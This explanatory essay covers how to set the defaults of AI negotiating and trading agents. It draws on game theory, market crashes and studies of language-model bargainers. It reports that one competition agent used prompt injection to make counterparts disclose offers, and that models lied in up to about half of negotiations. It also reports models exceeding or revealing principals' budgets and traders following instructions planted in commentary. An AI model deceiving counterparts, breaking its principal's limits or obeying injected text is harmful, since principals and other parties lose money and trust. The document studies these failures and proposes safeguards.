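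*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate more with agents that make decisions as they do. Nine models played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a score for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

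The models relied too much on the scores. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which would make it worthless. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were after reading each other's reasoning.

In a rough comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, enforceable contracts did better than mediation, which was followed by reputation and then repeated play. Similarity scores that the models worked out for themselves ranked anywhere from first to fourth, depending on the method. The result for contracts gives some support to deposits, which are a simple kind of enforceable contract.

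In Chicken, with a loss of 10 for a clash, most models without a similarity score yielded about 90% of the time, as in the equilibrium where both sides randomize. Almost any score made them yield more, usually every time. But at 0% similarity, Gemini 3 Flash yielded only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. The reasoning was that a completely different counterpart would do the opposite, so holding firm was safe.

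In Chicken, two copies of Gemma that wrongly believed they had nothing in common would crash every time. A counterpart that obtained a falsely high similarity score could hold firm against an agent that always yields because of that score. Even an accurate score gives limited protection. In Kundu and colleagues' model of this reasoning, mutual yielding is stable only between exact copies, and at any lower similarity an agent gains by occasionally holding firm. An agent should ignore a similarity score in Chicken unless someone it can trust has measured how both agents behave in such encounters.

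## Setting the defaults of a negotiating agent

A negotiating agent can yield a little at a time, unlike a car at a crossing, which either stops or keeps going. The agent can raise its offer by $5, wait for a reply and raise it again. Its default therefore consists of several settings, which the designer should fix before the talks start.

Suppose one agent is buying a used office printer from another. The seller's principal won't take less than $400, and the buyer's won't pay more than $500. Neither side knows the other's limit.

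| Setting | Possible value for the buying agent |
|---|---|
| Reservation price | $500 |
| Opening offer | $400 |
| Speed of concession | A tenth of the remaining gap each round |
| What it may disclose | Its offers and delivery needs, but not its limit or its deadline |
| When to walk away | After 20 rounds, or when the seller's final price is above $500 |
| When to ask the principal | Before agreeing to more than $470 or to an unusual term, and after any threat |

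### The limit and the opening offer

A reservation price depends on the best outcome a party can get elsewhere. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiating skill built from business-school cases, calls that outcome the party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If another shop sells the same printer for $480 plus $20 for delivery, a buying agent's reservation price is $500, however much money is in its principal's account. If the agent then finds a third seller asking $440 during the talks, its reservation price drops to $440 at once.

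Any price between the two reservation prices leaves both sides better off than no deal. In the printer sale, they gain $100 between them at any such price, and the price only determines how they share it. If the seller's floor were $520, no price would work for both sides, and the agent should leave without a printer.

The opening offer should leave room to move. How much it affects the final price depends on how fast each side concedes.

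### Half the gap or a tenth of it

Suppose the buyer opens at $400 and the seller at $500. In each round, each concedes a fixed share of the gap between their latest offers, and once the gap is $5 or less they split the difference. A patient seller concedes a tenth of the gap each round, while an impatient one concedes half.

| Buyer concedes | Patient seller | Impatient seller |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | $482 after 4 rounds | $450 after 1 round |
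| A tenth of the gap | $450 after 14 rounds | $418 after 4 rounds, if the seller stays |

The buyer that concedes slowly pays $32 less with either seller. The ratio of the two concession speeds determines the split, so a buyer that concedes five times as fast as the seller covers five-sixths of the gap.

But an impatient seller may also leave. If there is a 30% chance that it leaves after each round without a deal, the slow buyer gets the printer for $418 only 34% of the time. Its average gain is then $28, while the fast buyer is certain to gain $50. The slow buyer does better only if the chance of leaving is below about 15% a round. With the patient seller, somebody else may buy the printer during the 14 rounds, but conceding slowly is still better if the chance of losing the printer this way is below about 10% a round.

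A buyer that concedes quickly also gains little from a low opening offer. When both sides concede at the same speed, opening $20 lower reduces the final price by $10. When the buyer concedes five times as fast as the seller, opening $20 lower saves just over $3.

If concessions depend on the gap, the seller can influence them by changing its asking price. If the patient seller asked $620 instead of $500, the fast buyer would raise its offer towards $583, and only its $500 limit would stop it. The designer can avoid this by basing the schedule on the buyer's own figures, for example by raising the offer from $400 to $470 in ten steps of $7, whatever the seller asks. A seller that has learned this schedule will wait for $470, so the schedule should end well below the limit. The agent will then sometimes reach the end of the schedule with a seller whose floor really is $480, which is a good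 time to ask the principal.

The agent also needs a rule for when to stop haggling and accept. If the seller offers $455, the buyer can gain $45 by accepting. Holding out for another $5 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the seller is below 10%.

### How language models handle a budget

Language models don't always keep to limits like these. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, cars and houses from one another. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so some negotiations should have ended without a deal.

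Buyers broke their budgets at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4.1 at 2.18% and o3 at 2.73%. Sellers agreed to prices below cost at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%. No model broke a budget at or above the retail price, so these averages understate the risk for a buyer whose budget is below that price. GPT-4o judged whether the buyer had accepted an offer, and some of the recorded breaches may be misreadings. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the worst of them were small or old even then. Still, a purchasing department making 10,000 deals a year would have over 200 breaches at GPT-4.1's rate.

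A large budget caused a different problem. Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked early on. Sellers then based their price on that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Even when they didn't overpay in this way, buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the first price within budget. The average discount was almost nine percentage points lower at the least favourable budget level than at the best.

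Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. This happened most with weaker models on low budgets. To enter PieArena's main tests, models had to show that they would reliably walk away when no deal could suit both sides. Even so, a few of the 13 that qualified sometimes accepted deals worse than their alternative, in up to 5% of cases for ERNIE-4.5.

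A designer can prevent most of this by keeping the limit out of the model's prompt. The model gets a target, such as $440, and ordinary software checks every offer against the limit before sending it. The model can't reveal a limit it was never given, and the software will block an offer of $505 however persuasive the seller has been. Refusal messages should give little detail, though, because the model could otherwise infer the limit and reveal it.

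This also protects the limit from deliberate attack. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between agents whose instructions were written by 278 people from more than 40 countries. One of the agents that won the best prices used prompt injection, sending text that gets another model to depart from its instructions. It asked its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. When one then proposed something worse, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 12% of agents on how counterparts rated the experience.

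Agents sometimes lose money without such a trick. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

### Generous offers between models

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared how 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program traded. Players exchanged coloured chips in groups of three, and each player proposed three trades. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could sell them to one who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain.

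In the game with three colours, groups of people captured 59% of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, while the models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Many of the models' proposals would have gained them little or lost them money, and other copies of the model usually accepted these proposals.

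The purpose-built program estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted and refused, then proposed the trade it expected to gain the most from. Other players often rejected its proposals, but groups of these programs captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains. Firm bargaining had an advantage here because the programs accepted any trade that left them slightly better off. People might have refused such trades as unfair.

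A group of generous agents loses little overall, since what one gives away another receives. A generous agent would presumably lose much more against a firm counterpart, but Qian and colleagues never had people, models and programs play one another. The models they tested were also from 2024, so a designer can't use the results to judge how much a current model would concede.

PieArena provides newer evidence that points the other way. GPT-5, a model from 2025, negotiated the price of a property it was buying from business-school students who were finishing a course on negotiation. In 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, which was too close to an even split to count as a win. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan.

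A designer can't assume that a language model will be a soft negotiator. The same agent could concede too much when it runs on one model and demand too much on another, so the designer needs to recheck the settings whenever the model changes.

### Choosing a better model or a tougher style

In Project Deal, Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, all the real deals came from a version in which everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

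The company compared 161 items that sold in at least two of the four versions. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was selling instead of Haiku, and for $2.45 less when Opus was buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. The figures may slightly exaggerate the advantage, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

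The people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as the people with Opus did (4.06 against 4.05, where 4 meant fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

Telling agents to bargain hard, as some participants had, made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less. The participants were colleagues trading in a friendly market with $100 each to spend, so the result may not hold where more is at stake.

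Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment, in which employees' agents exchanged books. The Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) writes in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that half of the 201 employees' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Ruthlessness improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the model from Haiku to Opus improved it six times as much.

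Style did matter in Vaccaro and colleagues' much larger competition of 180,098 negotiations. The agents bargained over a rental contract, a job and the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 scored each agent's instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and pressing its own interests), and an agent could score highly on both.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental and job talks that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed more value when they made a deal, but their talks were longer and ended without agreement more often. The same trade-off can arise in the printer sale. An agent that gains $60 from a deal but closes 70% of its talks averages $42 per talk, while one that gains $50 and closes 90% averages $45.

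Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agents also had no history with each other and no future dealings. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating anyway.

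A designer can reconcile these results fairly well by treating manner and price separately. The agent can thank the seller, ask about the seller's needs and still stay at $430. Most of the firmness should come from the numbers, which the designer can control, because telling a model to be tough may have little effect on the price.

More evidence on which models bargain best will be available soon. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a comparison of five leading models to find which does better when two agents bargain, and why. The announcement doesn't name the models or the winner, so a designer can't act on it yet.

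Models that bargain firmly often lie. In PieArena negotiations between models, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when negotiating several issues and 50% when negotiating only a price. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that price negotiations leave more room for claims nobody can check, such as a rival offer. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the gains.

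The disclosure setting should therefore specify both what the agent may not reveal and what it may not invent. Saying "I can't discuss my budget" protects the principal's spending limit as well as a false figure would, without making the principal responsible for a lie.

### When a threat may be a bluff

Sometimes a counterpart demands a concession and threatens harm if it doesn't get one. Suppose a supplier's agent demands an extra $20 and says that it will otherwise cancel a delivery at the last moment, which would cause a loss of $100. The expected cost of refusing is $100 multiplied by the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, so the agent should pay only if that chance is above 20%.

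This assumes that no more demands will follow. If paying once brings three more demands of the same size, and the agent pays those too, giving in costs $80 and the chance has to be above 80%. If the chance of those three further demands is 50%, the expected cost is $50 and the threshold is 50%.

Paying may also fail to prevent the harm. The value of complying with any threat depends on how much it lowers the chance of punishment. If the supplier is 60% likely to cancel after a refusal and 50% likely to cancel after payment, paying reduces the expected loss by only $10. The agent should refuse and look for another supplier.

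To judge how likely a threat is to be real, the agent can ask whether the counterpart would still want to carry it out after a refusal. A printer seller that threatens to go to another buyer who has offered $460 would want to follow through if that buyer exists. In that case, the agent has learned that the seller's alternative is worth $460 and that it won't accept less. But a supplier that cancels a delivery loses its fee and gets nothing in return. It might still cancel to make its next threat more believable, or because its software cancels automatically when no payment arrives. Automatic execution makes a threat much more credible, so the agent should check such a claim before dismissing it.

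The calculation changes when a company sets one policy for all its agents, because counterparts who expect payment will make more threats. Suppose agents that pay receive ten $20 demands a year, while agents known to refuse receive two, one of which ends in $100 of harm. Paying costs $200 a year and refusing costs $100, even though an agent considering either of the two threats alone would expect to lose less by paying. Refusal has this advantage only with counterparts who know the policy and can still change their plans. Some researchers also propose training agents to have surrogate goals, which are harmless extra aims meant to draw threats away from what the principal values.

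No such formula should decide a threat to somebody's safety. The agent should pass it to a human at once.

### Why a flexible bargainer pretends to be stubborn

Some bargainers can't change their offers, such as a purchasing program with a fixed price written into its code. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed that even a small chance of meeting one affects how everyone else bargains. In their model, each side may be a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. The other side can't tell whether it is, so a flexible bargainer has a reason to imitate the stubborn type by making the same demand.

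Suppose the printer buyer insists on $430 and the seller on $470. Whoever gives in gains $30 and the other gains $70. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal to each side by 10%. By waiting a day instead of giving in, the buyer loses 10% of $30, or $3, but gains an extra $40 if the seller gives in that day. The expected gain equals the loss if the seller has a 7.5% chance of giving in each day. The same calculation applies to the seller, so in equilibrium each side holds out with a 7.5% chance of giving in each day.

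The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If the chance that it is stubborn was 5% at the start, it reaches 100% after about 40 days, by which time every flexible bargainer has given in. If both sides are stubborn, they never agree. A flexible bargainer gains $30 on average, the same as if it had given in on the first day, although splitting the difference that day would have given each side $50.

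A small advantage can make the contest much shorter. If the buyer loses only 5% a day to delay, the seller needs to give in at only half the previous rate to keep the buyer waiting. The seller then builds its reputation for stubbornness half as fast as the buyer does. It can't win a long contest, so there is a 78% chance that it gives in at the start, and the buyer's average gain rises to $61. The result is the same if both are equally patient but the buyer has a 22% chance of being stubborn instead of 5%.

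If everyone knows that the seller will give in eventually, while the buyer might be stubborn, the seller does best to give in at once. Using a model with a reputation for conceding carries this risk. However often the agent repeats a firm price, a counterpart that recognises the model will wait for it to concede. A limit enforced by separate software would help if the counterpart could know about it.

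Abreu and Gul's bargainers calculate all these probabilities exactly, which real agents won't do. The model is still a useful warning that a long silence from the other side is weak evidence of a fixed limit, since a flexible agent would also stay silent.

### Races to commit

An agent that can prove it will not change its offer doesn't need to imitate anyone. If the buyer visibly commits to paying no more than $430 and the seller can still adapt, the seller does best to accept. But the seller could instead commit to taking no less than $470, so each side has a reason to commit first. Two programs may both commit within the same second, before either has read the other's message.

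Suppose that without commitments the two sides would agree on $450 and gain $50 each. A side that commits alone gains $70 and leaves $30 for the other. If both commit, there is no sale and neither gains anything. Committing therefore gains a side an extra $20 if the other hasn't committed and loses it $30 if the other has. By the same break-even calculation as in Chicken, committing raises a side's expected gain when the chance that the other commits is below 40%. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each commits 40% of the time, 16% of sales fail, and each side gains $42 on average, which is less than the $50 each would gain if neither could commit.

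Threats can lead to a worse clash. One company may program its agents never to pay, so that nobody bothers to threaten them. Another may program its agents to carry out every threat, so that everybody pays. Each policy makes sense against a counterpart that adapts. But if the second company's agent demands $20 from the first company's agent and threatens $100 of harm, the first agent refuses and the second carries out the threat. This happens without either agent misjudging the other, because their designers fixed both policies in advance and left no way to change them.

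A designer can make a commitment less dangerous by specifying exceptions to it. The agent might refuse to pay more than $430 unless the seller produces a verifiable offer from another buyer or the principal approves a higher price. Exceptions weaken the commitment a little because the seller will try to trigger them, so they should depend on something that is hard to fake.

The two sides could also avoid the race by sending their limits to a neutral program that sets the price halfway between them. If both reported honestly, the price would be $450. But a buyer that reported $480 would pay only $440, and if the seller exaggerated as well, the program might find no deal even though one was possible. Qian and colleagues note that when bargainers have private information, no procedure can guarantee both that they make every worthwhile trade and that honesty is in their interest. Some worthwhile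 trades will therefore fail whatever defaults the two designers choose.

### What the principal signs and when to ask

An agent with limited authority is harder to pressure. If it can't agree to more than $470 without approval, the seller gains nothing by pressing it for $490, and the principal can still approve that price later. Asking for approval also gives the principal a chance to mention something the agent doesn't know.

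Suppose a seller's final price for a printer is $480, and waiting for the principal brings a 5% chance that the seller leaves. The deal is worth $20 to the buyer, so the delay costs $1 on average. If the principal knows of a similar printer for $440, asking saves $40. Ignoring the principal's time, the agent should therefore ask if the chance of that is above about 2.5%. On a $12 purchase, the principal's time would be worth more than the deal, so the agent should ask more readily when more money is at stake.

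Companies are still working out what an agent owes its principal and what it owes the other side. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about this. According to Colliander's summary of the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. It had explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The account relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

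A signed mandate would be a natural place to record the six settings, along with how the agent should treat a counterpart's mistakes. If the selling agent types $40 instead of $400, a buying agent that considers only price will accept immediately. A human lawyer would probably point out the error, partly because a court might refuse to enforce the sale. The principal should decide in advance whether the agent will do the same.

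A mandate works only as well as the agent understands what its principal wants. In Project Swap, agents chatted with people for five minutes about what they liked to read, then ranked ten books for them. The agents put pairs of books in the same order as the person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that missing information about the participants limited the market more than the way the agents traded. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need certification, as human brokers do, and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

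## Setting the defaults of a trading agent

The agents in the printer sale were haggling over a single deal. A trading program that quotes prices to everyone can instead handle doubt by charging for it. It posts a bid, the price at which it will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell. It earns the gap between them, the spread, from customers with ordinary reasons to trade, and this covers its losses to customers who know more than it does. The program therefore doesn't have to decide which kind of customer it is dealing with.

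### Working out the price of doubt

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how wide the spread has to be. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. A fraction m of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. The program can't tell the two groups apart, and competition keeps its average profit at zero.

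Call the ask A. Informed traders buy only if the asset is worth 100, so the next trader is an informed buyer with probability m/2, and the program then loses 100 − A. The next trader is an uninformed buyer with probability (1 − m)/2. The asset is worth 50 on average in that case, so the program gains A − 50. It breaks even when

m(100 − A) = (1 − m)(A − 50)

A = 50 + 50m

The same reasoning gives a bid of 50 − 50m. If 30% of traders are informed, the program should buy at 35 and sell at 65. If 80% are informed, it should buy at 10 and sell at 90.

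The spread exists because of adverse selection, meaning that an offer disproportionately attracts people who know it is bad for whoever made it. The program values the asset at 50 before anyone arrives. With m at 30%, the asset is worth 65 on average when somebody chooses to buy, so a program that sold at 55 would lose 10 per sale.

The next table shows what yielding, holding firm and withdrawing amount to in this market when 30% of traders are informed.

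| Bid and ask | Choice | Average result per trade | Result per trade if only informed traders stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | Yield | −10 | −45 |
| 35 and 65 | Break even | 0 | −35 |
| 20 and 80 | Hold firm | +15 | −20 |
| No quote | Withdraw | No trades | No trades |

To set its quotes, the program needs an estimate of m. If it assumes 30% when the true figure is 50%, it loses an average of 10 per trade. But it also learns about the asset from each order, which it couldn't do if it refused to quote. After selling at 65, it should move its quotes to 50 and about 78. Once customers have made five more purchases than sales, it should value the asset at about 96. If the asset really is worth 100, this takes about 17 trades on average.

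### When ordinary traders leave

So far the uninformed traders have accepted any price, but real customers leave if the spread is too wide. Suppose that of every 100 traders, 30 are informed, 40 will trade only at prices within 10 of the asset's average value of 50, and 30 will trade only within 20 of it. When the program quotes 35 and 65, the group of 40 leaves. Half of the remaining 60 are informed, so the program has to widen its quotes to 25 and 75, and the other 30 uninformed traders leave too. Only informed traders are left, and the program loses money on every trade until it stops quoting. As in the arms race model, a minority leads everyone else to the bad outcome.

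Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market tends to stay closed, because there are no trades to reveal the hidden information. Everyone could be better off if the program accepted losses on some trades and recovered them later. In this example, quotes of 40 and 60 would keep all 100 traders in the market at a loss of 5 per trade. But the program could recover that loss only if rivals didn't undercut it afterwards, so it may need some protection from competition.

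### Where else a price can replace the choice

A lender charges unknown borrowers more interest, and a purchasing agent can insure a prepayment to a new supplier. If 2% of new suppliers disappear with a $10,000 prepayment, the average loss is $200, so the insurance should cost a little more than that. Both methods work because money can make up for the loss and the two sides can agree on terms before taking the risk. But if the charge drives honest counterparts away, a larger share of those who remain will be dishonest, and the charge has to rise.

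A deposit avoids much of this problem because honest counterparts get it back, but it works better with the chair supplier than with the stranger buying shares. If the shares rise the next day, the trading program can't easily determine whether the stranger had inside knowledge or was lucky, and therefore whether to keep the deposit.

The car can't agree on a price with the pedestrian in two seconds, and no payment would make up for a death. Liability insurance compensates a victim afterwards, but that doesn't make it acceptable to keep driving. An agent deciding whether to release medical records to an unverified caller faces much the same problem, since a payment can't make the records private again.

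### When every program pauses at once

If a trading program can't account for its uncertainty in the prices it quotes, its usual fallback is to stop quoting. This protects its owner, but other traders may be relying on its quotes.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says that one firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. As prices fell, many other firms' automated systems paused so that staff could check what was happening. Offers to buy the main futures contract shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price began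 to recover.

Pausing was a reasonable default for each firm. But if a stock's only buyers are ten programs that all pause after a 3% fall, anyone who still needs to sell finds no buyer. If the programs instead paused at falls of 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10%, seven would still be buying after a 3% fall. But those seven would have to absorb all the selling, so each firm has a reason to be among the first to pause.

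Exchanges can require some firms to stay in the market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes market makers that must quote continuously so that others can always trade. This requirement achieves little unless it also limits the spread between their buy and sell prices. In 2010, some firms that had in practice withdrawn still met the requirement with placeholder quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent, and trades went through at those prices when the real quotes disappeared.

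### Forced sales in October 2025

Selling by default can do even more damage than pausing by default. Many cryptocurrency traders use leverage, trading partly with borrowed money and posting collateral to cover losses. If a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange liquidates the position, closing it by force before the losses exceed the collateral.

On 10 October 2025, the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, and Bitcoin fell 18% from its high, as *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) recounts. According to *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026), exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, including an estimated $3.21 billion in one minute.

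Forced sales push the price down, which triggers more forced sales. If every $100 of selling triggers another $80, the first $100 leads to $500 in total. If each $100 triggers another $100 or more, the selling continues until no positions are left to liquidate or enough buyers arrive.

Many buyers had left Hyperliquid, an exchange for crypto derivatives, before the cascade began. Sepper (2026) found in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* that offers within 1% of the market price had shrunk by 75% over the previous 36 hours, to $284 million. During the cascade, liquidity became so concentrated that the average market effectively relied on 2.8 equal-sized providers, down from 8.7.

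Hyperliquid had charged for this kind of risk in advance, through fees paid into an insurance fund. But the fund held only about $25 million, and the losses it was meant to cover came to $304.5 million. When a fund falls short, exchanges close winning traders' positions to make up the difference. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions Hyperliquid closed this way at about $2.05 billion, mostly within five minutes. An agent using one of those positions to offset a risk elsewhere would have lost that protection when it most needed it.

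Sepper calculates that a formula based on that morning's offers would have called for a fund of $312.6 million, very close to the actual losses. But the match depends on using a multiplier of 2. Sepper considers multipliers from 1.5 to 3 typical, which would give a fund of between $234 million and $469 million. Even the lowest figure is more than nine times what the fund held.

### Language-model traders that react alike

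The programs behind these two crashes followed fairly simple rules. Language-model agents can read and weigh the news, but they can still react similarly to it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each manage 300 shares and showed them an unsourced, false report that the company was under investigation. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, nearly always the whole holding.

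Wang and Saxena then used these response rates in a simulated market where each agent made a decision every four minutes. The false report lowered the price by 0.1% without agents and by almost 10% with 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived faster than other traders could absorb them. Agents could also worsen a crash they hadn't started. A 9.2% fall became 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when prices dropped, but stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents, which ignored price changes.

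Mixing the three models didn't prevent the crash after the false report. Spreading out the agents' decision times helped more. With 400 agents, it cut the share of runs with a crash from 100% to 13%, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not average out their mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of the average error of N agents is

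ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't. In a test of seven models, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could never fall below about 0.010 for a group, however large. If the errors had been independent, the variance for 100 agents would have been 0.0002.

More capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues compared 21 pairs of models, but all the pairs came from the same seven models, so the statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In their simulated market, language models kept prices closer to the asset's true value than random traders did, as long as their information was sound. When every agent read commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its true value, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary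 also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read.

### Whether to halt or sell

Many traders use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once losses reach a set level. In Wang and Saxena's market, giving every agent a stop-loss at 3% turned 400 of 450 shocks into a fall of more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. Agents that stopped trading at the same loss and kept their shares added nothing to the 9.2% crash.

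Another rule froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall, without waiting for the model to respond. It reduced the drop after the false report to 1.1%. But in a calm hour it also halted DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times, so a designer has to weigh protection against false alarms.

When the simulated asset really did lose 8% of its value, agents without these limits sold so heavily that the price fell below its new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. This is evidence against the objection that halting harms investors by trapping them in a falling share.

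These results depend on the other traders in the simulation, who always buy when the price is below the asset's value and never pause. Halting an agent in that market removes a seller, whereas many of the programs that paused in 2010 had been buyers. A designer should therefore find out whether the agent is likely to be buying or selling in a crash. An agent that manages savings can usually stop trading. One that provides quotes should widen its spread and offer smaller amounts for as long as it can afford to before withdrawing.

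### Limits imposed from outside

Since a firm gains by leaving early, regulators and exchanges impose some defaults on everyone.

| Limit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Halts the whole market after a large fall | US exchanges stop for 15 minutes after a 7% fall |
| Price band | Blocks trades too far from recent prices | Large US shares must stay within 5% of their five-minute average, and trading pauses if the price is stuck at the edge for 15 seconds |
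| Position or order limit | Caps what a trader can hold or order | US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits |
| Kill switch | Cancels a trader's outstanding orders | EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have one |

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. None of the seven that had released their code enforced a position limit outside the model. Most of this code was for research and couldn't place real orders, but a company that connected it to a brokerage account would have to add these controls itself.

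An exchange's limits are no substitute for the agent's own defaults. The price band in the table never triggered a pause in 300 simulated runs with the false report. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price.

### Selling before the halt

A circuit breaker can also cause some of the selling it is meant to stop. Suppose an investor needs cash today, and a further fall would close the market until tomorrow. Selling now would cost the investor 2 because the price is too low, and being caught by the closure would cost 10. The investor should sell if the chance of a closure is above 20%. Each sale brings the closure nearer, which gives others more reason to sell. As in a Stag Hunt, everyone would be better off waiting, provided the others wait too.

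Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the magnet effect. In their model, prices swing more and trading speeds up as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their market data support these predictions.

In January 2016, China's new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after 7%. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the system. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts had failed to calm the market. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, another study of those four days, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

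Evidence from the four US halts of March 2020 is also mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7% threshold, but on three of the four days they then stayed close to it for most of the session. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The effect of a halt is hard to isolate in any of these cases because a market close to its threshold is usually already falling quickly.

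The magnet effect is probably strongest when a halt could last all day, as in China, because investors then have more to fear from being caught in one. A designer can make a halt less harmful to an agent by keeping enough cash in reserve for it to get through a day without trading. If the reserve cuts the loss from being caught from 10 to 3, the agent should sell early only when the chance of a halt is above 67%.

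## Training an agent to follow the chosen default

A stop-loss or a price limit takes only a few lines of ordinary code. Other defaults, such as when a buying agent should stop trusting a seller, are harder to write down. For these, the designer has to instruct or train the model, and training can easily produce a different default from the intended one.

### Where to set the default

| Place | What it controls well | How it fails |
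|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule outside the model | Hard limits on price, speed or access | Blocks only the routes it covers, and can't judge a case nobody foresaw |
| Prompt | Targets and instructions for one deal | The model follows it unevenly, and a counterpart's messages can pull against it |
| Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good responses | Habits in situations like the examples | Habits spread to situations where they don't belong |
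| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes | Long encounters where the designer can score the result but can't write out each correct move | The model learns whatever its score and its partners reward |
| Written principles used in training | Manner and judgement in new situations | Too general to set a threshold |

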